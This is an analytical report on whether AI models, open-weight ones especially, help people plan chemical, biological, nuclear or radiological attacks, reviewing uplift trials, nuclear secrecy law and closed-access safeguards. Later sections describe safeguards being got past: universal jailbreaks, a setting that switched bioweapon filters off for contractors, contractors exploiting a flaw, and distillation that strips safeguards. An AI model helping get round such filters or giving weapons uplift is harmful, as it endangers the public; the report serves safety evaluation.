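Written questions and laboratory work differ mainly in how much of the task the model can do by itself. On a written question, the model can produce the whole answer and the novice only has to accept it. In a laboratory, the model can describe what to do, but the person has to find the right bottle, keep the sample clean, notice when something looks wrong and describe it accurately. An expert can often tell when the model's advice is mistaken, but a novice might follow it and discover the problem days later.

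Success in the laboratory also required completing several tasks in a row. For example, an unaided novice might have a 60% chance of completing one task, 30% for a second and 35% for a third (these figures are invented, and the tasks are assumed to be independent). The chance of completing all three is 6.3%. If a model raises the first chance to 75% but not the others, the overall chance becomes 7.9%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that would mean about five successes without the model and six with it. That difference would be indistinguishable from luck, even though the model would have been a real help with the first task.

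The same arithmetic means that progress on one task can matter later. If better models also helped with the two harder tasks, raising the chance of success on each to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 27%. The early gains in the laboratory trial are therefore worth watching, even though they did not increase the number of completions.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing effect sizes from such different studies. It recommends measuring several abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. The two trials fit that advice. Models from 2025 gave novices a large advantage at finding and applying written knowledge, but the laboratory trial did not establish that this advantage carried over to finished physical work.

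### The dispute over unwritten skill

A common explanation for poor laboratory results is that a model can't pass on much of experts' tacit knowledge. The Wilson Center's argument for publishing open models depends partly on this claim.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments overrate this barrier. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce infectious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe it in words.

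They then questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about a laboratory procedure relevant to making dangerous viruses. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If that is right, withholding newer weights cannot remove the existing risk, because Llama has been public for years.

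Hong and colleagues' trial, published two months later, supports part of this argument. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, since people usually learn from a mentor how to keep a culture sterile and judge by eye whether it is healthy. Videos may have conveyed some of the skill that written instructions leave out, which would fit both groups' high opinion of YouTube. So calling a task "tacit" isn't enough to show that a novice can't do it.

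The trial is evidence against the stronger claim that accurate guidance from a model is enough. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' instructions, whereas the trial's participants had to recognise good instructions and carry them out. About 95% of the novices with models failed to complete the core tasks, even though their models were newer and had no safety filters, and they were given a laboratory.

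However, some of those failures had little to do with unwritten skill. Participants chose the wrong materials partly because the models gave them wrong information, which better models could correct. The trial gives good reason to doubt that 2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but much less reason to think that the same obstacles will stop novices who use later models.

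### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI's trial of its own model, Beam, is the most direct comparison between a new open-weight release and an older one. The company published Beam's weights on Hugging Face on 16 October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*) and the trial results in its technical report in November. Kimi K3 was a natural comparison because Reflection AI was promoting Beam as an alternative to Chinese open models (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

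Reflection AI recruited people with no science background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, relying only on the assigned model. Nobody did any lab work. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted requirements that the consulting firm Nemesys Insights wrote with outside specialists. The score depended mostly on how many requirements a plan met, and partly on how far it got through the stages in order.

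| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from one person who used Kimi K3 and scored 56. Without that person, Kimi K3's mean would fall to about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but describes it as slight evidence that Beam is the safer of the two.

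Beam may have scored lower in the human trial because it refused more often. On SecureBio's benchmark of biology requests that a model should decline, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Their scores on practical questions about dangerous viruses differed by only one percentage point. Reflection AI doesn't describe removing either model's refusals for the trial. If refusals explain the gap, the gap would shrink for anyone who downloads Beam and removes its refusals.

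#### How ten people can miss a large effect

In an invented trial, two of ten people succeed with one model and five of ten succeed with another. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would divide the seven successes at least this unevenly about 35% of the time (a two-sided P value of 0.35), so the researchers couldn't rule out luck.

In a trial with ten people per group, if two people in one group succeeded, eight in the other would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the models' true success rates were 20% and 50%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 13% of the time. If 20% and 50% of people succeeded in groups of 50, the P value would be below 0.01.

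Other small trials have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial by Anthropic, with eight to ten people per group, which reported that Claude Opus 4 improved scores on a planning task by a factor of 2.53. Zhang and colleagues say that this and similar results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on the model. A small trial can justify a precaution, because a company doesn't need to be certain of a danger before guarding against it. But a small trial that finds no difference is poor evidence that a model is safe.

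Small groups are a bigger problem when studying weapons risk, because the rare success matters most. If a model would enable one novice in 50 to write a workable plan, a group of ten would include no such person 82% of the time. The one high score in the Kimi K3 group could be a sign that the model enables a few novices, or it could come from an unusually capable person who would have done well without it.

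#### No internet-only group

A group with only internet access would have made it easier to tell these explanations apart, but Reflection AI describes no such group. The trial therefore gives a little evidence about whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, but none about how much either model adds to ordinary search. If ten people using search alone had also averaged 6.6, Kimi K3 would have added nothing, but if they had all scored zero, the score of 56 would seem more likely to be due to the model.

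Reflection AI nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores offer some support, since most participants made no real progress with either model, regardless of how they would have done with a search engine. But the participants had no science background, worked for five hours, and couldn't use the internet alongside the model. The result is weak evidence about a biology student who has a month and can use both a model and the internet.

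Kimi K3 was a sensible comparison for Reflection AI's own decision because the company's rule was that Beam should not materially add to the danger from comparable open models. The trial was too small to establish with much confidence that Beam met even that rule, but it was only one part of the company's evidence. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### The Threshold Exceedance study

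A much larger planning study, published in July 2026, included the internet-only group that the Beam trial lacked. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon's responsible-AI group and Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, whose plans covered all four classes of weapon. The paper doesn't name the unreleased model, which participants knew only as "FarSite". It was almost certainly Amazon's own, since the paper describes changes to the model's core training.

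The researchers wanted to turn the vague phrases in company safety policies, such as "expert-level instruction" and "material uplift", into tests that a model could pass or fail. They call these tests Threshold Exceedance Criteria. Besides defining who counts as a non-expert and which attacks are serious enough to study, the framework sets four conditions for the model itself:

- **Material uplift:** plans made with the model must be better than plans made with the internet, by a margin that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.
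- **Expert-level instruction:** experts must rate the model's teaching as equal to that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in at least 10% of cases.
- **Interactive instruction:** more than 70% of the plans made with the model must involve scientific or technical instruction from it.
- **Reliability:** experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success must exceed a level based on real historical cases.

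A model has to meet all four criteria before the researchers declare uplift in a domain. A model that writes excellent explanations therefore meets only some of them if people could have made equally good plans with a search engine.

#### Making a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between help creating a plan from nothing, which they call generative uplift, and help improving an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. They divided participants into three groups to measure both. One group wrote plans with the internet on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. The other two groups took part for one day, one using only the internet and the other using the model from the start.

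To measure generative uplift, the researchers compared plans written with the model on the first day to all plans written without it. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared each plan before and after its author got access to the model. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings from technical specialists and experts on terrorism or security operations, who didn't know which plans involved the model.

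An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and covered at least 10% of the scale (ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). Both kinds of uplift had to meet this standard on the same measure.

That rule protects against false alarms, but it could also miss a real danger. A person who wants to make a plan from scratch benefits from a model that is good at that, even if the model is poor at revision. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one domain, the two effects were both significant but in opposite directions.

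Another weakness of the revisionist uplift measure is that no internet-only group came back for the second day. Nobody knows how much the plans would have improved with four more hours and a search engine, so some of any improvement may come from the extra time.

#### Results by class of weapon

| Domain | Plans made with the model | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Reliability condition |
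|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | No | 69% | Partly met |
| Biological | 94 | No | 19% | Not met |
| Radiological | 78 | Yes | 68% | Met |
| Nuclear | 91 | No | 26% | Not met |

The model gave interactive instruction in at least 96% of cases in every domain, so that condition did not distinguish the domains. Only the radiological domain met all four conditions. The clearest gains there were in the technical quality of plans made from scratch, and the historical level to exceed for reliability was lower than for the other classes of weapon.

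The chemical results show that a model can give good answers without providing uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, but plans made with its help weren't materially better than those made with the internet. The model may have explained well what people could already find, or the plans may have failed for reasons that better explanations didn't address. The non-scientific parts of revised chemical plans improved somewhat, but not enough to meet the standard.

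Biology showed the least uplift. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result may come from the tasks, since their test questions each had one correct answer, whereas these participants had to produce a plan covering everything from obtaining materials to carrying out an attack. A model's help with one part may hardly change experts' opinion of the whole plan. The models and participants also differed, so the study doesn't show that biological risk is generally lower than radiological risk.

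Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the experts could be wrong about which would work. Their estimates are more useful for comparing plans made with and without the model than for predicting how often a real attack would succeed.

After the radiological result, the developers added training examples aimed at the problem and updated the system that moderates the model's conversations. In a retest with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. This matters for open release because published weights would have included only the extra training, which a determined user might have been able to reverse.

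## Nuclear and radiological weapons

Amazon's July 2026 study found no material uplift for nuclear weapons, but it didn't test weapon design or construction. Gupta and colleagues had participants in the nuclear group play a black-market smuggler who had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. The study therefore provides little evidence about models' knowledge of weapon design or of the industry that produces the material. There is little public evidence on either subject for closed models and even less for open-weight ones, partly because American law limits who can write the tests.

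### Why material is the main obstacle

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice enriched uranium or plutonium. A state has to produce it in large plants that are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a February 2025 safety report on a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, makes this point when it assesses nuclear risk. Even if a model explained the physics perfectly, its user would still need the plants or somebody willing to sell the material.

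This protection depends on governments guarding the material well. A group that bought or stole enough of it would no longer need the industry, and its lack of knowledge would matter much more. Robert Selden, a career weapons physicist, thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Few groups have either the skill or the resources, but a model might help with the skill.

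Unlike nuclear weapons, radiological devices don't need fissile material or the industry that produces it. Hospitals and factories around the world use radioactive sources, so regulators can't confine them to a few guarded plants. Specialists generally expect a radiological device to cause contamination, expense and fear, but far fewer deaths than a nuclear explosion.

### The Nth Country Experiment

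In 1964 an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Officials called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many states would follow the four that already had them. The laboratory gave the task to young physicists, three in all, who had recent doctorates and no access to weapons secrets. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records.

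So by the 1960s, public literature was enough for capable physicists to complete a design on paper, though perhaps not for other people. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, and said these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, as saying that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off".

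Livermore let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because it feared that an expert's raised eyebrow might tell them whether they were on the right track. A model that reads a user's work and comments on it could give the same kind of help if its comments were right. In briefings after the experiment, Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think that passing on understanding is much harder.

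A model with a search tool could gather the same kind of literature in far less time and explain it to people Livermore would never have selected. But the experiment produced only a design. An appendix to the report estimated that making the fissile material would be the major expense of production, with several hundred people on the payroll. A government that can make the material can generally hire good physicists too, so the people who would learn most from a model are usually those furthest from having any material.

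### The *Progressive* case

Fifteen years after the Livermore project began, the US government went to court over an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, planned to print. The freelance journalist Howard Morland had compiled it from public sources, and the magazine argued that any diligent person could have found the same material. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous once somebody has selected and combined them.

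Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against Morland's article in March 1979. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) reasoned that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed enough expertise to tell what was relevant, and had to ask the right questions or guess well. Readers of the finished article would not need to repeat that work.

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large and sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He worried that a medium-sized nation might use the article as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

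The ruling matters for language models because a model with a search tool selects and combines public material. If Warren was right, it isn't enough to show that every fact in a model's answer is already on the internet. The case is imperfect evidence for this because the injunction didn't rest on compilation alone. Warren also found that some of the article's concepts were not public, and the physicist Hans Bethe said much the same in an affidavit.

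No higher court ruled on the case because the government dropped it during the appeal, after other people had published similar information. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as precedent in decisions about classified information. The outcome resembles the marginal-risk argument for publishing a model's weights, which holds that suppressing one more copy achieves little once an equivalent is public. Warren, however, thought delay could be valuable in itself. He conceded that more countries would probably get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but thought the time it took them could be critical with weapons of mass annihilation.

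The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, anticipated the present debate in a brief it filed in the case. It suggested that recombinant DNA might one day both reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and raise questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

### Restricted Data and the problem of writing a test

The law behind the *Progressive* case, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, also makes it hard to test language models. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

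Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is "born secret", which means the law classifies it from the moment anyone creates it, however they worked it out. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that this rule may well apply to AI models and might override attempts by individual states to regulate nuclear and radiological information.

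To test realistically whether an open-weight model could help with weapon design, a university researcher needs difficult questions with correct answers. Even answers the researcher works out from published physics may be Restricted Data as soon as they exist. The Atomic Energy Act also forbids anyone to communicate such data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. A researcher who posted the test on a public website would find it hard to deny having such a reason. If the test stays private, someone still has to grade it, and a good answer from the model might itself be Restricted Data.

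The same rule applied to the Livermore physicists, who received security clearances before they started because the law would classify whatever they designed. Six decades later, the Department of Energy still withholds the list of unclassified publications they read. A list of public sources can evidently be sensitive when a successful designer has chosen them, and a model that picked out the same publications would give its user information the government keeps secret.

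American law has no comparable rule for biology, which helps explain why SecureBio can recruit virologists, write hard questions and let companies publish their models' scores. Nuclear testers without a clearance must limit their tests to unclassified engineering and leave out some of the most important steps. Stewart also mentions that governments control the export of technical assistance with weapons-related technology, so a company might break the law if its model gave such help to a foreign national.

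### What developers have tested

Developers have published the results of only a few tests of AI models on nuclear topics. Two of these tests are sets of multiple-choice questions described in OpenAI's deep research system card. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets, and OpenAI kept them off the internet so that models could not look up the answers.

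| Question set | Questions | Subject | Result for deep research with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual nuclear knowledge | 222 | Nuclear engineering, mostly topics relevant to nonproliferation | About 3% better than o1 |
| Radiological and nuclear expert knowledge | 87 | Expert and unwritten knowledge, links between fields, calculations | 74%, the highest of the models tested |

These results are dated, since OpenAI's o1 is from late 2024, but they bear on whether search helps. If the 3% means three percentage points, the gain over o1 on the larger set is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Every model except the older GPT-4o scored about the same. This suggests that search adds little to what a model knows about general nuclear engineering, perhaps because it had already learned most of it from textbooks. Multiple-choice questions can't test whether search would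 help someone assemble a long piece of work from scattered papers, as Morland and the Livermore physicists did.

The 74% is also hard to interpret. The test had 87 questions, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. OpenAI's discussion of the result gives no human expert score for comparison, whereas on its biology tests OpenAI could say whether a model beat the scientists.

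OpenAI concluded from the unclassified information available to it that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It warned that it couldn't properly assess some steps in making a weapon because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

Two months later, OpenAI revised its risk framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critical analysis of the revision, finds that it prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose these risks partly because it considered them measurable and "net new". Nuclear weapons fit both criteria poorly, because outsiders can hardly measure the risk and the knowledge is decades old. OpenAI may still test its models for nuclear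 risks, but the framework doesn't single out those tests.

Many other tests with broad labels have the same gap. WMDP has no nuclear section, although its full name includes the words "weapons of mass destruction". *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a chapter on CBRN weapons, but the automated tests it names, which include WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and the Virology Capabilities Test, cover only those two fields. Amazon also uses studies with human participants. A reader who saw only that the model had passed its CBRN evaluation could easily assume that the automated tests had covered nuclear weapons.

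### Anthropic's filter for nuclear queries

Anthropic partly solved the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller model that labels conversations, and announced it in 2025.

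Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA or see the agency's secrets, so the two tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80. Among real users, nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of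 the rest (both figures are invented), it would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though testers who write deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than someone posing as a student.

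Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but the NNSA seems very unlikely to share its list with Chinese open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI or Z.ai.

### No public nuclear test of an open-weight model

A search found no published tests of what open-weight models know about nuclear weapons, though one may exist. Several works that sound relevant measure something else. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios to test what models recommend in crises, arms control and disputes over proliferation, but it doesn't measure technical knowledge. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) found very large differences in how readily ten commercial models answered CBRN requests, but a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that its answers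 are correct. Gupta and colleagues tested a closed model.

The lack of a test is not evidence that the models are safe. The leading open-weight models score about as well as closed ones on general science questions, so they probably know at least as much unclassified nuclear engineering as o1 did in 2024. No public evidence shows how well they would do on the harder parts of the subject.

The US government is in the best position to test open-weight models for nuclear weapons information. With a closed model, the NNSA and the developer must agree on a secure way to work together, whereas a weapons laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it on its own classified computers without telling anyone. Some laboratory may already have done so, but the results would almost certainly be secret. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026)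 is evidence against such tests having taken place. Citing two sources, it reported on 4 August that the administration had told leading AI companies it would not safety-test open-weight models. CAISI has assessed Chinese open-weight models, but its July report on GLM-5.2's safeguards dealt with biology and hacking.

A government could publish its conclusion about a model without publishing the test. For example, it could say that cleared experts found that the model gave no significant help beyond what unclassified sources provide. Outsiders would be unable to check this, but they would know more than they do now.

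### What the radiological result implies

Amazon's study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which fits poorly with the view that information about them was never scarce. People with modest training evidently didn't make good plans from public information alone, and the model helped them use it.

This may be partly because a radiological plan has fewer difficult stages than a biological one, so better information has more effect on the whole plan. On average, experts gave the radiological plans made with the model at least a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 7% to 11% for the other classes.

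Differences between the groups make that comparison less reliable. Participants in the radiological group needed at least one college course that covered radiation, while those in the nuclear group needed no relevant training and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The radiological participants may have been better able to ask good questions and use the answers. The nuclear smuggler also had ten times the budget of the attacker in the other three scenarios. The study therefore can't establish that models generally help more with radiological weapons than with nuclear ones.

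Someone with a better plan would still have to obtain a radioactive source. The practical lesson is probably to guard those sources better, because that works against an attacker who uses an open model, a closed model or no model at all.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so they are likely to provide similar uplift if it came from a general ability to explain public physics clearly, but they might not if it came from something specific to Amazon's model. Repeating the radiological part of the study with Kimi K3.1 Pro would help show which explanation is right, and would raise fewer secrecy problems than testing help with weapon design.

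### Secrecy or scarcity

In *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), Muth, who teaches law and policy in Chicago, takes the materials argument further than almost anyone else. He argues that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material, rather than secrecy about weapon design, keep the world safe. The technology is decades old, he writes, and knowledge of it spreads every year, while uranium gets no more common and hardly any easier to enrich. He would publish tested designs for simple weapons so that states determined to have them would not carry out dangerous experiments in secret. He compares this to Volvo letting every carmaker use its three-point seat belt. He calls his position a minority view and makes an exception for "dirty bombs" (radiological devices that use explosives).

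If Muth is right about secrecy, open-weight models add very little nuclear risk, regardless of what information they contain. Burr agrees that access to fissile material is the most significant barrier, but still thinks that releasing design information "requires the utmost caution". The two positions are compatible because custody of the material sometimes fails. If someone steals it, the need for design knowledge is a second barrier. Muth's argument is about states that build their own weapons, so it doesn't show that this barrier is worthless against thieves.

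Alternatively, models might help governments and well-funded groups, which have money and engineers but lack experience. Stewart thought in 2024 that writing code to simulate designs and processes was likely to be one of the main ways models could assist weapons programmes. He noted that engineers already had specialist software for this, some of it free, so a model would at first mostly make that software easier to use. Models have become much better at writing code since then.

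A government with a secret weapons programme has more reason than most users to prefer open weights. If it typed its questions into an American company's service, staff or the NNSA's filter might notice them. It could instead run a downloaded model on computers with no outside connection and fine-tune it on its own technical documents. Stewart expected training on specialised data to remove one limit of early models, their lack of insight into particular fields.

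How much a model would help a country build a nuclear weapon depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose a country needs eight years to produce its fissile material and three years to complete a design, and works on both at once (these numbers are invented). It will have a weapon in eight years. A model that cut the design work to one year would save no time, because the country would still be waiting for the material. A model that cut production time by only 10% would bring the weapon forward by almost ten months.

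Muth's argument is therefore strongest for design and weakest for production, because the scarcity he relies on exists partly because the engineering is hard. None of the published tests measures how much time a model would save an engineering team on that work.

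## What closed access prevents, and what recorded misuse shows

Anthropic can use the NNSA's warning signs only because it controls how people access Claude. That control also lets it block requests, vet customers, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes in unusual detail how the company uses these powers against chemical and biological weapons, though the company had to correct part of the report in August.

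### How Anthropic protects its stronger models

Models that Anthropic considers too weak to help an attacker much, such as Claude Sonnet 4, get refusal training, a usage policy and channels for reporting problems. Models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 also get filters that block information someone would need for a known chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic designed its filters on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, because the process is slow and complicated. The company is therefore much less concerned about a trick that extracts one answer than about a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question without making the answers worse. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly known on no more than one day in every five to ten. If a novice needed help on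 30 separate days and a jailbreak worked one day in ten (invented figures), the project would take about 300 days.

Anthropic admits that the assumption could be wrong. A novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and the company is less confident in its protection against that. The AI commentator Zvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone stuck at only one or two points in a project might need only one good conversation to get past them.

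To find faults before attackers do, Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month take part. It also hires firms to search criminal forums. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against the filters. Its testers found some privately, and the company had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Most of those jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse. According to Zvi, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, so the company's own searches probably miss some.

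Some customers have good reasons to ask questions that the filters block. Anthropic vets them by hand and exempts those it approves. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them in February. American officials with security clearances use an unfiltered version on isolated government networks. Since November 2025, each employee of a large organisation has had to show that they need an exemption. An attacker could still try to become a trusted customer or take over a trusted customer's access, which Anthropic considers unlikely but "not implausible".

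Looking for suspicious patterns has been harder to put into practice than most lists of safeguards suggest. In 2025 Anthropic planned to review past conversations to find jailbreaks, but by February it had made this a lower priority because the results didn't give it enough to act on. Its threat investigators, who look into accounts and the people behind them, had more success.

### Eleven months without filters

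In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk that its models added through known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". At the time, tens of thousands of people were using its stronger models without the bioweapon filters. Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered use in its next risk report, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

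From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters for contractors who rate and test models for Anthropic, along with the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations. About 50,000 contractors had this access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker, and Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have gained access.

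The raw transcripts still existed, so the company could look back. It had a Claude model check everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| From deliberate safety testing | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses. This is reassuring about the 62 but less conclusive about the 378 safety tests, because up to about a tenth of those could have problems even though a random sample of 30 showed none. Anyone posing as a safety tester would have been among the 378. The check would also have missed anyone whose questions looked harmless to the model that flagged conversations.

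Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February rating from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, ran without biological filters for about two of the weeks that the flaw was open. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

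These failures count against treating closed models as safe. The filters may have worked well where they were running, but nobody had checked that they were running everywhere. Zvi similarly says that if he heard someone had defeated the filters, he would suspect that the person had bypassed them without needing a jailbreak. The incidents also show the advantage of keeping control, because Anthropic could close both gaps for everyone and search a year of conversations for damage, while a developer that had published the weights could have done neither.

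### The cost of false alarms

A filter strict enough to stop most attackers also stops many honest users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the filter flags a question, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, so people who asked about their own laboratory results or a biology lesson often got its answers.

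Anthropic accepted these errors because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. It says building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a new filter that, in its tests, reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85%. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

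Even after the update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology or drug development, because Opus 5 still answered questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design in its place. Anthropic wants to solve this by verifying scientists and giving them wider access. That may suit a university laboratory in a country Anthropic serves, but laboratories elsewhere can't apply. They can, however, download Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a drawback of closed access, and it mostly affects scientists who would never have misused the model.

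### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Closed access offers no protection once a model's weights have leaked. Anthropic believes its security would stop most thieves, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. A thief could use the weights privately or offer other people a version without safeguards. Zvi criticises Anthropic for still treating theft by states as out of scope in August, when it had a more capable model that it used only internally.

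Competitors can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing the file. In distillation, a developer collects many of a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is a normal technique when the developer has permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) says that seven Chinese laboratories had done this to Claude covertly since February. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. Both companies publish open-weight models.

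Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its figures. If Anthropic is right, a closed model can raise the risk from open ones even if its filters block every dangerous answer. Keeping a model closed would then, in part, only delay the risks of releasing it openly.

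### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from two of its models. The models were Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and the more tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5. The order relied on export-control law, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that it came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

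Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day because it could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Fable 5 was back in service by 7 August, when Anthropic updated the biology filter.

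No publisher of weights could have complied, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working. The power to switch off a model in an evening would be extremely valuable if the model turned out to be dangerous after release.

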